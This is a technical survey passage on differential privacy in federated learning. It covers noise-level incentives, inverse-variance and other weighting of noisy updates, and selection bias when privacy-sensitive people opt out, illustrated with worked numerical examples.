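Tsoy and colleagues measure an organisation's loss as the square of its privacy loss plus λ times its squared error, where λ is the importance it gives to accuracy. They define

ζ = λ / (λ + κ²ρ²),

where κ reflects how much privacy a given amount of noise protects and ρ is the precision of the organisation's own data. The value of ζ is close to 1 for an organisation that cares mostly about accuracy and close to 0 for one that cares mostly about privacy. Noise levels that leave everyone better off exist exactly when the ζ values of all organisations add up to more than 1.

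If every organisation has ζ = 0.2, at least six are needed to collaborate. A very privacy-sensitive organisation adds little to the sum of the ζ values, but it doesn't stop the others from collaborating, because the server can give it more noise. One solution sets the precision of each organisation's message in proportion to its ζ.

Tsoy and colleagues also derive the best common noise level for identical organisations. The following figures come from their formula with κ = ρ = 1 and λ = 0.25, which gives ζ = 0.2. The noise variance is relative to the variance of an organisation's own estimate, and the gain is the fraction by which collaboration reduces the loss an organisation would have working alone.

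| Organisations | Noise variance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no benefit possible | 0% |
| 6 | 51 | 1% |
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 68 | 88% |

When the number of organisations grows from 100 to 1,000, each adds more noise and still gains more, because there are more messages to average. Tsoy and colleagues generalise this to a wide range of preferences. They show that a single noise level benefits everyone once there are enough users, provided that users fall into a limited number of types, no user can learn a perfect model alone, and the error vanishes as the group grows. This agrees with Bassily and colleagues' finding about one central ε, but Tsoy and colleagues show only that a suitable level exists, not that it is close to the best.

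Individual noise levels matter more in small, varied groups. In simulations with five organisations whose λ values varied widely, levels proportional to ζ always gave the server more precise information than the best common level, and the advantage was larger when the organisations cared little about accuracy. With a different measure of privacy, based on how well others could reconstruct the data, the common level did better when accuracy mattered a lot. The privacy guarantee covers single records, and the theorems for training a model apply to a simple class of problems that excludes neural networks.

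Everyone benefits only if the server knows how the organisations weigh accuracy against privacy. Tsoy and colleagues assume that organisations know their own λ, but point out that a company's concern for privacy may be a fear of losing customers, and that this fear is harder to express as a fixed number.

### When the server cannot check the noise

With local noise, users add the noise themselves, whether the server imposes one ε or offers several. A hospital that has agreed to ε = 4 could add the noise for ε = 1, and its update would just look noisier. The token scheme described earlier has the same weakness.

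*Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023) proposes a penalty that doesn't require the server to know how much noise anyone added. It also shows that the price of anarchy in its model is infinite. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of the total cost when everyone acts selfishly to the lowest possible total cost. With sufficiently unfavourable parameters, then, clients who choose their noise selfishly can raise the total cost by any factor.

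After each round, the server measures the distance between each user's update and the average of all updates, and charges the user in proportion to the square of that distance. It then pays every user the same fixed amount, set so that payments and charges are expected to balance. Adding noise to an update tends to move it further from the average. With ten users, the expected squared distance includes 81% of the user's own noise variance and only 1% of each other user's. If the server sets the right rate for the charge, it can lead selfish users to add the amount of noise that minimises the total cost.

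To find that rate, the server must know how sensitive each user is. A second version handles two types of users when the server knows only how common each type is. It adds a reward based on everyone's reported sensitivity, and the paper proves that users then report truthfully and add the right amount of noise. In simulations with 100 users and handwritten digits, the penalty reduced total costs most when the two types were equally common.

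The penalty also falls on users with unusual data, because such data moves an update away from the average. The formula for the expected penalty includes only noise, as if all users' updates would otherwise be identical. Suppose that 100 users each add noise with a variance of 1, and that one user's exact value differs by 2 from everyone else's. The expected squared distance from the average is about 1 for most users and about 5 for that one, whose penalty is therefore about five times as large for the same noise. A hospital with unusual patients would have a reason to leave, or to send an update closer to everyone else's than its data supports.

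The server must also see each update separately to calculate the penalty, which secure aggregation prevents. Bassily and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs as another remedy. A user's device can prove that it drew the noise according to the agreed procedure without revealing the noise or the data. Such proofs would enforce an agreed ε without penalising anyone for having unusual data, but they wouldn't stop users from picking the strictest option on the menu.

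## Combining updates that carry different amounts of noise

A server that offers several privacy options receives some updates that are much noisier than others. If it weights them equally, the noisiest ones can ruin the result. It can give noisier updates less weight, but then users who chose strict protection have less influence on the model. If their data differs from other users' data, the model fits the population as a whole less well.

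### Weighting by inverse variance

Suppose user i sends a value with variance vᵢ, and all the values have the same expected value. The server multiplies each value by a weight wᵢ and adds them up, with weights that sum to 1. The result has a variance of Σ wᵢ²vᵢ. Moving a tiny amount of weight from user j to user i changes this variance in proportion to wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ. At the best weights no such move helps, so wᵢvᵢ must be the same for everyone, which gives

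wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / Σ (1/vⱼ).

This rule is called inverse-variance weighting, and the variance of the result is 1/Σ(1/vⱼ).

For example, suppose 100 users each hold a value between 0 and 1 and add Laplace noise locally. Eighty choose ε = 0.5 and 20 choose ε = 4, and the values within each group have a variance of 0.05. With the noise, each report has a variance of 8.05 at ε = 0.5 and 0.175 at ε = 4. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives each user at ε = 4 46 times the weight of a user at ε = 0.5, and the 20 together get 92% of the total weight. The variance of the estimate falls from 0.065 with equal weights to 0.008.

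Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the 20 users. If the server ignored the 80 users in the strict group, the variance would be 0.0088, so including them reduces it by only 8%.

### The bias from unequal weights

The rule is best only if both groups have the same average. Suppose the strict group's average is 0.7 and the other group's is 0.4, so the average of all 100 users is 0.64. The equally weighted estimate centres on 0.64, but the inverse-variance estimate centres on 0.424 because the other group's 20 users get most of the weight. The better estimate is the one with the lower mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

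| Users | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

With 100 users, inverse-variance weighting is still slightly better, because the noise adds more error than the bias does. With 1,000 users in the same proportions, the error from equal weighting is a tenth as large, while the error from inverse-variance weighting barely changes, because adding users doesn't reduce bias. Equal weighting becomes better at about 120 users. With a million users, it would be better even if the two groups' averages differed by only 0.004.

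Given the true difference between the groups, a server could choose weights in between. In this example, it would give the strict group 41% of the weight with 100 users, for an error of 0.034, and 72% with 1,000 users. But the server has to estimate the difference from the noisy reports. With 100 users, that estimate has a typical error of 0.33, larger than the true difference of 0.3. With 1,000 users, the typical error is 0.10, so the server would probably detect that the groups differ.

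*Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024) studies the case where the server has no information about how privacy choices relate to the data. It develops methods for estimating averages and frequencies that allow for any relationship, and others for data that is probably only weakly related to privacy choices, such as the region where people live. In the example with 100 users, a server that guards against the largest possible difference between the groups, which is 1, would give the strict group 73% of the weight. That is close to the group's 80% share of the users, so the server would weight people almost equally.

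Unequal weights are much less useful when a trusted server adds the noise. Cyffers and Ziani give the best weights for this case, which are proportional to each user's ε up to a cap. In the example, the cap is 1.5, so users who accepted ε = 4 get a guarantee of ε = 1.5 and count three times as much as the strict users, instead of 46 times. These weights reduce the variance only from 0.0013 to 0.0011. If the groups' averages are 0.7 and 0.4, the bias raises the total error to 0.0058, more than four times the error with equal weights. A trusted server therefore has little reason to favour users who accept weak privacy when it estimates an average.

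Cyffers and Ziani also describe the case in which weighting helps most. Suppose one user accepts ε = 1, two accept 1/2, four accept 1/4, and so on. A server that discards everyone whose ε is below a cut-off gets about the same noise wherever it puts the cut-off, whereas a weighted average reduces the noise by using every level. The advantage grows with the number of levels, but with three levels weighting can reduce the squared error by at most a factor of nine.

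### Weighting in federated training

Weights matter more in federated training, where every parameter gets its own noise. Aldaghri and colleagues proposed a weighted method for this setting in 2021, called FedHDP. Each round works as follows:

1. Each selected device trains the model and clips its update as usual. With the update, it returns a yes-or-no signal of whether the update was within the clipping bound. The server adds noise to the share of "yes" signals and uses it to move the bound towards the median update length.
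2. The server averages each privacy group's updates and adds that group's noise, as described earlier.
3. It combines the group averages, counting each user in the stricter group as only a fraction r of a user in the other.
4. Each device also trains a personal model on its own data, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model. The personal model never leaves the device.

For a simple statistical model, Aldaghri and colleagues proved that the best r is the variance of a less private user's update divided by the variance of a more private user's update. This is inverse-variance weighting again. In the example above, r would be 0.022. As the noise grows, the best r approaches zero, so the server should give the strict users' updates almost no weight. The proof assumes that users' privacy choices are unrelated to their data.

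They also proved that, with noise, each user does best with a personal model even if everyone has the same kind of data. A user's own data contains no noise, so it deserves more weight in that user's model than it gets in the shared one.

For neural networks, no formula gives the best r, so Aldaghri and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledge that this search reveals something about users' data and that they did not count that privacy loss.

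They tested the method on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers. A random 5% of users opted out of protection, and the other 95% had ε = 0.6. The appendix gives results for three settings of the personal models. These settings don't affect the shared model, so for that model the results amount to three runs of the same experiment.

| How the server combined updates | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
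| Same noise for everyone | 77.6% | 70.1% |
| No noise for the 5%, equal weights | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| FedHDP with r = 0.01 | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the 5% (r = 0) | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| No noise for anyone | 89.7% | 89.7% |

In the paper's main results, which are from the best runs, equal weights appeared to do worse than uniform privacy, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Equal weights could hardly have helped, because the private users' heavily noised updates still got 95% of the weight. With r = 0.01, they got about 16%.

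FedHDP also beat training on the 5% alone by about four percentage points, so the private users improved the model even at ε = 0.6. This is an argument against discarding them.

The benefit was much smaller in a test with handwritten letters and digits, where private users had ε = 4.1. Accuracy was 75.4% with uniform privacy and 76.5% with FedHDP, compared with about 82% without noise. When the strict option is fairly weak, it adds less noise for the weights to suppress.

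### When the people who opt out have different data

In those tests, the users who opted out were no different from the rest. Aldaghri and colleagues expect that the people who opt out in practice will include enthusiasts, beta testers, volunteers and company employees, whose data may well be unusual.

An extreme test case had 2,000 simulated users, each holding images of a single digit. Only users who held the digit 7 opted out, and they made up 5% of the total. Everyone else had ε = 3.6. The table gives the shared model's accuracy on users' own data, with the results for random opt-outs in the last column.

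| Weight r of private users | Opt-outs, all with 7s | Private users | Private users if opt-outs were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise for everyone | – | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 90.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.025 | 98.2% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 7.1% | 90.6% |

When the server ignored the private users, the model apparently labeled every image a 7. Its accuracy on the general test set was 10.3%, about the share of 7s in that set. When the users who opted out of privacy were chosen at random, ignoring the private users gave 90.6% accuracy, because the remaining 5% of users together had examples of every digit.

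The same weight can therefore help or harm private users. At r = 0.025, they did better than under uniform privacy if the opt-outs were random, but worse if only holders of 7s had opted out. At r = 0.1, the table shows a small gain for them when only holders of 7s had opted out, but in the other two runs their accuracy was 88.6% and 88.7%, about the same as under uniform privacy. Nearly all the benefit went to the users who had opted out.

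The overall accuracy at r = 0.1 was 90.4%, but this figure doesn't show the 7.5-point gap between the two groups. Aldaghri and colleagues could measure the gap and find a suitable r because they had test data from both groups. A real server would need to measure accuracy separately for each privacy option and protect the strict users' test results as well as their updates.

Even when users opt out at random, the shared model can be much more accurate for them than for the others. In the test with letters and digits, with r at 0.01, the model was 86.7% accurate for users who had opted out and 77.3% accurate for the others. Both groups had the same kind of data, but the model learned the first group's handwriting better because each user in it counted a hundred times as much as each of the others.

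### Better accuracy as a reward for less privacy

Aldaghri and colleagues see this advantage as an incentive to opt out. In practice, users would run their personal models, where the gap was smaller.

| Personal models | Uniform privacy | FedHDP, private users | FedHDP, opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.6 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Letters and digits, ε = 4.1 | 74.7% | 81.2% | 84.7% |

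The largest gain from opting out in the main results was 3.5 percentage points, for letters and digits. Since the opt-outs were random, this is a reasonable estimate of what an average user would gain by giving up protection, and of what private users lose by keeping it. Private users were still 6.5 points better off than under uniform privacy, because other people's cleaner updates had improved the shared model.

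The private users don't always gain. In the test with the digit 7, too small an r made the shared model worse for them than it was under uniform privacy. Their personal models were still almost perfect, but only because each user had a single digit to recognise. Personal models also can't help when the server needs one model for the whole population, or when a new user has no data yet.

The reward for opting out of privacy depends on how the server tunes the method. When Aldaghri and colleagues let the personal models for letters and digits drift further from the shared model, users who had opted out did one to two points worse than private users in most cases.

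The reward also shrinks as more people opt out. If r is 0.01, each user who opts out has about 17 times the average influence on the model when 5% of users do so, but only twice the average when half do. An offer that attracts a few enthusiasts may therefore not attract many others.

Opting out means giving up all protection, which is a large sacrifice for someone who cares about privacy. A menu could offer a weak privacy option such as ε = 4, but updates from users who chose it would be noisier than updates from users who opted out entirely, so they would get less weight and probably a smaller gain in accuracy. Aldaghri and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unfair to private users, and recommend studying such social effects before deployment.

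Using the same ε for every group can make results more even. *FedMentor* (2025) trained language models on mental-health texts from three datasets, each with its own privacy level, and measured how often the responses were free of toxic language. When all three had ε = 1 instead, the scores ranged only from 99% to 100%, and text quality changed little. The test covered three groups and one small model, so it shows only that separate privacy levels can cause unequal results.

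### Noise-based weights for language models

More recent work uses the weights as a deliberate reward. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small add-on made of two narrow matrices multiplied together. The add-on has less than 5% as many parameters as the model. Each user trains one on their own data, adds Gaussian noise to it and sends it to the server.

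The server estimates how much noise each user added instead of asking them, so users gain nothing by lying about their ε. To estimate one user's noise, it finds the main directions in which everyone else's updates vary, removes the part of that user's update that lies along those directions, and treats the size of the remainder as the amount of noise.

Each user's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of their noise, not its variance. A user with eight times as much noise gets an eighth of the weight instead of a sixty-fourth. In the example with 100 users, this would give the 20 users at ε = 4 two thirds of the weight instead of 92%. With group averages of 0.7 and 0.4, the error would be 0.035, lower than with equal or inverse-variance weights. But with 1,000 users, the error would be 0.021, more than three times the error with equal weights.

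A user with more weight influences the shared model more, so the model should work better on that user's task. In the experiments, users chose among four noise levels by trial and error. After each round, they compared results using the model's accuracy on their data plus a bonus for noise that reflected how much they valued privacy. They gradually settled on the level that had worked best for them.

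Kou and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated users, each with 500 training texts. The table shows how accurately the shared model sorted texts by topic under this method and under two existing methods that ignore noise when combining updates. The average amount of noise was the same for all three methods.

| Model and dataset | FedIT | Flora | WinFLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, news | 24.6% | 22.6% | 75.2% |
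| GPT2-Large, news | 65.3% | 62.5% | 79.8% |
| TinyLlama, encyclopedia | 42.6% | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT2-Large, encyclopedia | 40.0% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| TinyLlama, newsgroups | 31.8% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT2-Large, newsgroups | 32.4% | 40.1% | 44.7% |

The largest gain, about 50 points, came where the older methods did no better than guessing among the four news topics. In most other cases, the gain over the better of the two older methods was 5 to 15 points.

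Weighting can't make up for a shortage of updates with little noise. When Kou and colleagues made users value privacy more, TinyLlama's accuracy on news fell from 83.5% to 30.7%, and GPT2-Large's fell from 79.7% to 50.8%. Their method also did much worse when users' data differed more.

Average noise fell when Kou and colleagues increased the number of users, whereas in Bassily and colleagues' model people add more noise as a group grows. Going from 6 to 14 users lowered the average from 60% to 51% of the maximum for TinyLlama and from 71% to 49% for GPT2-Large. Kou and colleagues explain that users compete for a fixed total weight and get more of it by sending less noisy updates. This may not hold for very large groups. Among a million phones, even a user with ten times the average weight would barely affect the model, and so would gain nothing noticeable by reducing their noise.

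Giving more weight to less noisy updates matters most to participants with unusual data. Someone whose data resembles everyone else's gets a suitable model whatever their weight, so they lose little by keeping their privacy. A hospital with unusual patients needs more weight to get a model that works for those patients, so it faces the most pressure to reduce its noise.

A hospital with unusual data might get too little weight even if it added no noise, because the server could mistake the unusual part of its update for noise. Kou and colleagues assume that useful information recurs across users. In tests where users had different mixes of the same topics, their noise estimates differed from the true values by less than 1% on average, but no user in those tests had a kind of data that nobody else had.

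### Other methods, and what the server has to know

Some methods limit the noise before the server combines the updates. *PAC-DP* (2026) sets each user's clipping threshold according to their ε, because tighter clipping reduces noise, which matters more for users with strict privacy. The method learns a threshold for each ε before training. In tests with handwritten digits and small photographs, it improved accuracy by up to 26% over fixed thresholds. Its privacy guarantee covers single records.

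*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) changes how often the server selects each user. It chooses the selection probabilities that minimise the expected training error, given each user's privacy level. This improved accuracy on small photographs by up to 10%. Like the sampling methods described earlier, it can bias the model if users with strict privacy settings have different data from other users.

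Any method that weights updates by their noise requires the server to know how noisy each one is. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) shows how a curious server could misuse this knowledge when users add noise locally. The server trains a program to remove noise of a known strength from updates. It uses the cleaned updates to infer what kind of data a user has, and to recognise the same user in later rounds by the similarity of their updates. This can work even if an intermediary has removed the users' names. People who chose a large ε are the most exposed because their updates contain the least noise.

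Riya and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary group users with compatible privacy levels and shuffle the individual parameters of their updates within each group. The server can still weight each group by its noise, but it no longer receives any user's complete update. In FedHDP, the server needs only the sum of each privacy group's updates, so it could instead run secure aggregation separately for each group. WinFLoRA could not use secure aggregation in this way because its server must examine each user's update to estimate its noise.

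## Detecting and correcting for people who do not contribute

Weights can restore the influence of users whose updates are noisy, but people who do not contribute send no updates to weight. Their absence does little harm if they resemble the contributors, but it distorts the result if their reason for staying out is related to their data.

Suppose that 10% of people have an illness, and that 30% of them contribute, compared with 60% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 30 with the illness and 540 without it contribute, so the server estimates a rate of 30/570, or 5.3%. Out of a million people, 570,000 contribute, and the estimate is still 5.3%. The typical sampling error shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.03, but the estimate stays 4.7 points too low. A random sample of 40 people would give an estimate about as accurate as the one from these 570,000 volunteers.

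The error equals the covariance between joining and having the illness (a measure of how much the two vary together), divided by the share of people who join. Here that is −0.027/0.57, or −0.047. Neither number depends on how many users there are or on ε, because the noise averages out to zero.

The same error affects a model that predicts the illness from symptoms. If ill people are half as likely to join, and joining depends on nothing else, the model learns odds of illness that are half the true odds, so a patient with a 50% chance of being ill gets a prediction of 33%. If joining depends instead on something the model takes into account, such as age, its predictions for each age can still be right, although they are less precise for ages with few contributors.

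The participation cutoffs described earlier show how such a gap could arise. The strict option in that example had ε = 1, a reward of 2 and a fixed cost of 0.5, so everyone with a privacy sensitivity c of up to 1.5 joined. If c were spread evenly from 0 to 5 among people with the illness and from 0 to 2.5 among the rest, 30% of people with the illness would join, compared with 60% of the rest. The table shows what happens if the server raises the reward.

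| Reward | Ill people who join | Others who join | Total turnout | Rate the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 57% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | 97% | 7.2% |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Raising the reward from 2 to 3 brings in almost everybody but leaves the bias unchanged, because participation grows by the same proportion in both groups. The bias starts to fall only once everyone in the less sensitive group is contributing.

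Without assumptions about the missing people, the server can only narrow the true rate to a range. With 430 out of 1,000 missing, that range runs from 3%, if none of them are ill, to 46%, if all of them are. At 98% turnout, it would be only two points wide. Ghosh and Roth's auction for a count tolerates selection because it buys data from nearly everyone, which keeps the range narrow. Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods*, note that the auction's accuracy guarantee holds however people's privacy costs relate to their data, even though buying from the people least sensitive about privacy may bias the count.

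### Who opts out in practice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018 requires websites to ask for consent before tracking visitors, which let researchers study what happens when people can refuse. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that places advertisements on travel websites around the world. The company recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files in the browser, so anyone who refuses consent disappears from its data. The paper compares how the data changed in major European countries and in countries where the law did not apply.

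The number of cookies fell by about 12.5%. The share of remaining cookies that the company saw repeatedly rose by 8%. If that rise came entirely from the change in which cookies remained, the missing cookies had been less than half as likely as the average cookie to reappear.

Aridor and colleagues consider two explanations. Some people who refused may previously have protected their privacy by deleting cookies or browsing privately, which made one person look like many short-lived visitors. Others may have been occasional visitors who trusted the site less than regular customers did. Advertisers gradually raised their bids for the remaining visitors, which fits the first explanation better. Once the duplicates are gone, purchases become easier to trace to an advertisement.

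Only the second explanation is selection bias in the usual sense. In the first, people who had been adding noise to the data stopped contributing, which made the remaining data look cleaner. Users of a strict privacy option might likewise stop contributing if the server withdrew that option. The company's predictions of who would buy did not become significantly worse, and the fall in its advertising revenue was not statistically significant, so a business watching those figures would have had little reason to worry about the people it had lost.

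The study measures the effect of the law as websites applied it, and some sites did not comply. The law's arrival may also have made people think more about privacy than usual. Because the company could not observe anyone who refused, the researchers had to infer who had left from the change in who remained.

The way a company asks also affects who contributes. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) asked more than 5,000 Facebook users and online panellists how much they would want to be paid to share their Facebook data. They randomly varied the default and the range of prices shown. People who had to opt out of sharing asked for 22% less than people who had to opt in. People shown a range of $0 to $50 asked for 37% less than those shown $50 to $100. A 2023 draft reported effects of 14 to 22% for the default and 37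 to 53% for the price range, so the exact sizes depend somewhat on the analysis.

Some groups of consumers responded more strongly to this framing and already placed a lower value on their privacy. A company that picks the framing that brings in the most data can therefore make the data less representative. Suppose a company pays $30 for data from two groups of equal size. The minimum payments people will accept are spread evenly from $0 to $100 in the first group and from $0 to $60 in the second, so the company gets data from 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. If a new default lowers these minimums by 10% in the first group and 40% in the second, 33% of the first group and 83% of the second contribute. Total turnout rises from 40% to 58%, but the second group's share of the data also rises, from 63% to 71%.

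### When a person's price reveals their data

The server could try to correct the imbalance by paying privacy-sensitive people more, but a high price can reveal private information. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits an oncologist and afterwards wants much more for her data. Their main auction ignores this leak. They also examine a stricter model, in which ε has to cover both a person's data and their reported privacy cost c, and in which outsiders see the total payment as well as the estimate.

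They proved that if c has no upper limit, no scheme that asks people for c and always pays them at least their privacy cost can give a useful count in this model. "Useful" means better than always guessing that half the population has the illness. The proof has four steps:

1. An accurate count has to respond to the data. For any data set, the estimate falls in either the lower or the upper half of the possible range at least half the time. Say it is the lower half. If everyone had the illness, the estimate would have to fall in the upper half at least two thirds of the time. The probability of a high estimate must therefore be able to grow by a factor of at least 4/3, which requires the ε values of all participants to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.
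2. Each person must receive at least cε. If everyone's c is 1,000 or more, the total payment can never be below about 288.
3. Differential privacy limits how much a change in people's c can change the probability of any total payment. If a payment of 200 is impossible in one population, it must be impossible in all of them, because any multiple of zero is zero.
4. Since c has no upper limit, the same argument rules out every finite payment.

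The server could avoid the contradiction by setting a maximum c. But people whose c is above the maximum would then decline to contribute, and Ghosh and Roth point out that this could skew the estimate in a way the analyst cannot measure.

Two later papers avoid the result by changing its assumptions. *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2018) describes a surveyor who stops random passers-by and offers each a fixed price for answering a question under a given ε. The surveyor never asks anyone to report c. If too many people refuse, the surveyor approaches a new group with a higher price, and continues until almost everyone in a group accepts. The estimate uses only that last group. To hide individual decisions, the surveyor adds a little noise to the count of acceptances used to decide when to stop, and to the final estimate.

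To get within ten percentage points of the true rate at least two thirds of the time, the surveyor approaches at least 10,000 people per round and stops when about 98.75% accept. In the illness example, everyone without the illness and seven out of eight people with it would then accept. The estimate before adding noise would be 8.75%, much closer to the true 10% than the volunteers' 5.3%. The price, paid to everyone who accepts, would have to cover a c of about 4.4, more than three times the population's average of 1.4. Ligett and Roth did not try to find the smallest group sizes that would work, so a real survey might need fewer people.

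This is possible because the surveyor doesn't compensate people who refuse. If mostly ill people turn the offer down, a refusal is evidence of illness, and a person who refuses may end up worse off than if nobody had asked. People can decline the offer but can't avoid receiving it. Ligett and Roth call this part of their scheme the "Harassment Mechanism", and argue that surveyors in public places already work this way. A server that shows an offer on randomly chosen phones would work the same way.

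*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) keeps the promise to compensate people for everything they reveal, but assumes that the server knows how c is distributed among people with each kind of data. The server then offers everyone the same contract, with payments that depend on the person's data and are set so that the same share of each group accepts.

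For a target of 60% in the illness example, the contract would pay 1.5ε to people without the illness and 3ε to people with it. Because both groups accept equally often, a person's decision does not reveal whether they are ill, and the people who accept are a representative sample. The server also adds noise to each payment, since the amount would otherwise reveal who is ill.

That noise has to be large enough to hide the difference between the two payments. At ε = 0.5, a healthy participant would receive 0.75 on average, but about 30% of the time the payment would be negative and the participant would owe the server money. Fleischer and Lyu guarantee only that people benefit on average.

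The contract also depends heavily on the assumed distributions. Suppose c among ill people actually runs from 0 to 10, rather than from 0 to 5 as assumed. Only 30% of them would accept, and the server would estimate that 5% of people are ill, half the true rate. Overall turnout would be 57% instead of the expected 60%. With 1,000 people, that shortfall is about twice the usual chance variation and would be easy to overlook.

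### Trading bias against variance

A server with a limited budget may have to accept some bias. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, Liao, Su and colleagues look for the best compromise between bias and variance when the server knows the distribution of privacy costs but not how they relate to the data. Users first decide whether to join a platform. The server then selects each user who joined with a probability that depends on the cost they report, and pays only those it selects. Users can misreport their costs but not their data.

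Because costly users are less likely to be selected, the server divides each selected person's value by their selection probability, so someone with a 25% chance of selection counts as four participants. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, removes the bias caused by uneven selection among people who joined. It can't correct for people who never joined, because their selection probability is zero.

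Liao and colleagues therefore assume the worst about them. For yes-or-no data where people with higher costs are more likely to have a "yes", they take the possible bias to be

(1 − θ)(1 − m),

where θ is the share of people who joined and m is the average among them. This treats every missing person as a "yes". In the illness example it comes to 0.43 × 0.947, or 0.41, which gives the same upper limit of 46% as before. The assumption about costs does help with the lower limit, which rises from 3% to 5.3%, because the missing people must be at least as likely to be ill as the contributors.

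The server minimises a weighted sum of this bias and the variance. When the budget is small, the best selection probability is inversely proportional to the square root of a user's virtual cost (their own cost plus the effect on other people's payments), so a user with four times the virtual cost has half the chance of selection. Recruiting more people reduces the bias, and selecting a larger share of those who joined reduces the variance, but both draw on the same budget. Even with a small budget, the server can get an unbiased estimate by persuading everyone to join and then selecting, and paying, only a few.

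The paper also explains why people who care about privacy may join anyway. Other people's data reveals things about those who stay out, so they lose some privacy anyway, and the reward only has to cover the additional loss from joining. If half of each user's privacy loss in the illness example would happen even if they stayed out, the joining cutoff would double from 1.5 to 3. Everyone without the illness would join, along with 60% of those with it, and the server would see a rate of 6.25% instead of 5.3%. The data would be slightly more representative, and the server could get the same participation with a smaller reward.

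More leakage doesn't always increase turnout in this model. Payments fall as leakage grows, but the server may spend the savings on selecting more of its existing participants.

Someone who joins with a very small ε also contributes almost nothing. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* considers a population in which half the users want no privacy and the other half want almost total privacy. If privacy choices are unrelated to the data, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of users, because the half who want no privacy are representative of everyone. If the two may be related, the worst-case error does not shrink as more users join. For example, if 20% of the half who want no privacy have some trait, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and more users would not narrow that range.

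The same paper suggests weighting each user in proportion to 1 − e^(−ε), so a user at ε = 4 counts about 2.5 times as much as one at ε = 0.5. This rule of thumb did well in experiments under both assumptions. It applies when a trusted server adds the noise, and only to people who have joined.

### Paying and reweighting missing groups

Correcting for people who do not contribute can work when the server has the right information. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* evaluated two strategies firms could use to counter the bias caused by people's privacy choices, and found that both reduced it when the firm used the data to draw conclusions about consumers.

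The most direct remedy is to offer a higher reward to the groups that are missing. The server must know which groups these are and how much more it would have to offer for them to contribute. Rewards based on region or type of phone reveal little new information, because the server usually knows these already. A reward for having an illness requires participants to prove that they have it, which reveals the information that federated learning was supposed to keep on the device. A higher reward for everyone avoids that disclosure, but as the table above shows, it may have to be very large to reduce the bias.

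Reweighting gives more weight to contributors from groups that rarely join, without changing the rewards. If the server knew that 30% of ill people and 60% of the others had joined, it could multiply their contributions by 1/0.3 and 1/0.6. The 30 ill contributors would then represent 100 people and the other 540 would represent 900, which gives the correct illness rate of 10%. But the server can't learn these two percentages from the contributors alone.

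In practice, a server would estimate the chance of joining from things it knows about everyone, such as age. This works if people of the same age are equally likely to join whether or not they are ill. Suppose half the population is old, with an illness rate of 18%, and half is young, with a rate of 2%. If 30% of old people and 60% of young people join for reasons unrelated to illness, the illness rate among those who join is 7.3%, and weighting by age corrects it to the true rate of 10%. If the illness itself keeps people away, as in the original example, weighting by age changes the estimate only from 5.3% to 5.5%.

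Other statistical corrections also need assumptions about the missing people. The Heckman correction, for example, uses a theory of why some people are missing to extrapolate from those who are present. Ligett and Roth see its assumptions about the data as its main limitation. Their own scheme doesn't need a theory of why people are missing, because it gets nearly everyone to answer.

Reweighting also reduces privacy or accuracy. A person with a larger weight can change the result more, so the server must add more noise to give them the same ε. With a trusted server, the weights above would require about 1.9 times as much noise in the average as equal weights. In federated training, the server must apply the weights after clipping, since clipping a large update back to the usual length would undo the weighting. If the missing groups are the most privacy-sensitive, their few contributors probably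 send the noisiest updates, and inverse-variance weighting gives those updates the least influence.

### Checking against a reference sample

A small random sample in which nearly everyone takes part can reveal bias in data from a huge number of volunteers. The server picks people from the full list of users, not just from those who have joined, and pays them enough that very few refuse. In the illness example, a sample of 500 people would give an estimate with a typical sampling error of 1.3 percentage points. If 2% of them refused, their absence could add at most two percentage points of error.

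Where noise is added matters much more in a small sample. At ε = 0.5, noise added by a trusted server would give the average of 500 people a typical error of 0.6 points. If each person added noise locally instead, the error would be about 13 points, larger than the rate itself. At ε = 4, local noise would add about 1.6 points. Without a trusted way to add noise centrally, the reference group would therefore have to accept much weaker privacy or be far larger.

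A reference sample of 500 people is too small to train a large model, but it can help correct the data from volunteers. If 10% of the reference sample are ill but only 5.3% of the volunteers are, this suggests that ill people join about half as often as others, so the server can give their data twice the weight. Sampling error alone would put that weight between about 1.7 and 2.3. This corrects only for the trait measured, so the server's operator has to decide beforehand which traits might matter and ask the reference group about them.

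The burden falls on the people in the sample, who did not volunteer and may find a large payment hard to turn down. Those who refuse still reveal some information, as in Ligett and Roth's scheme.

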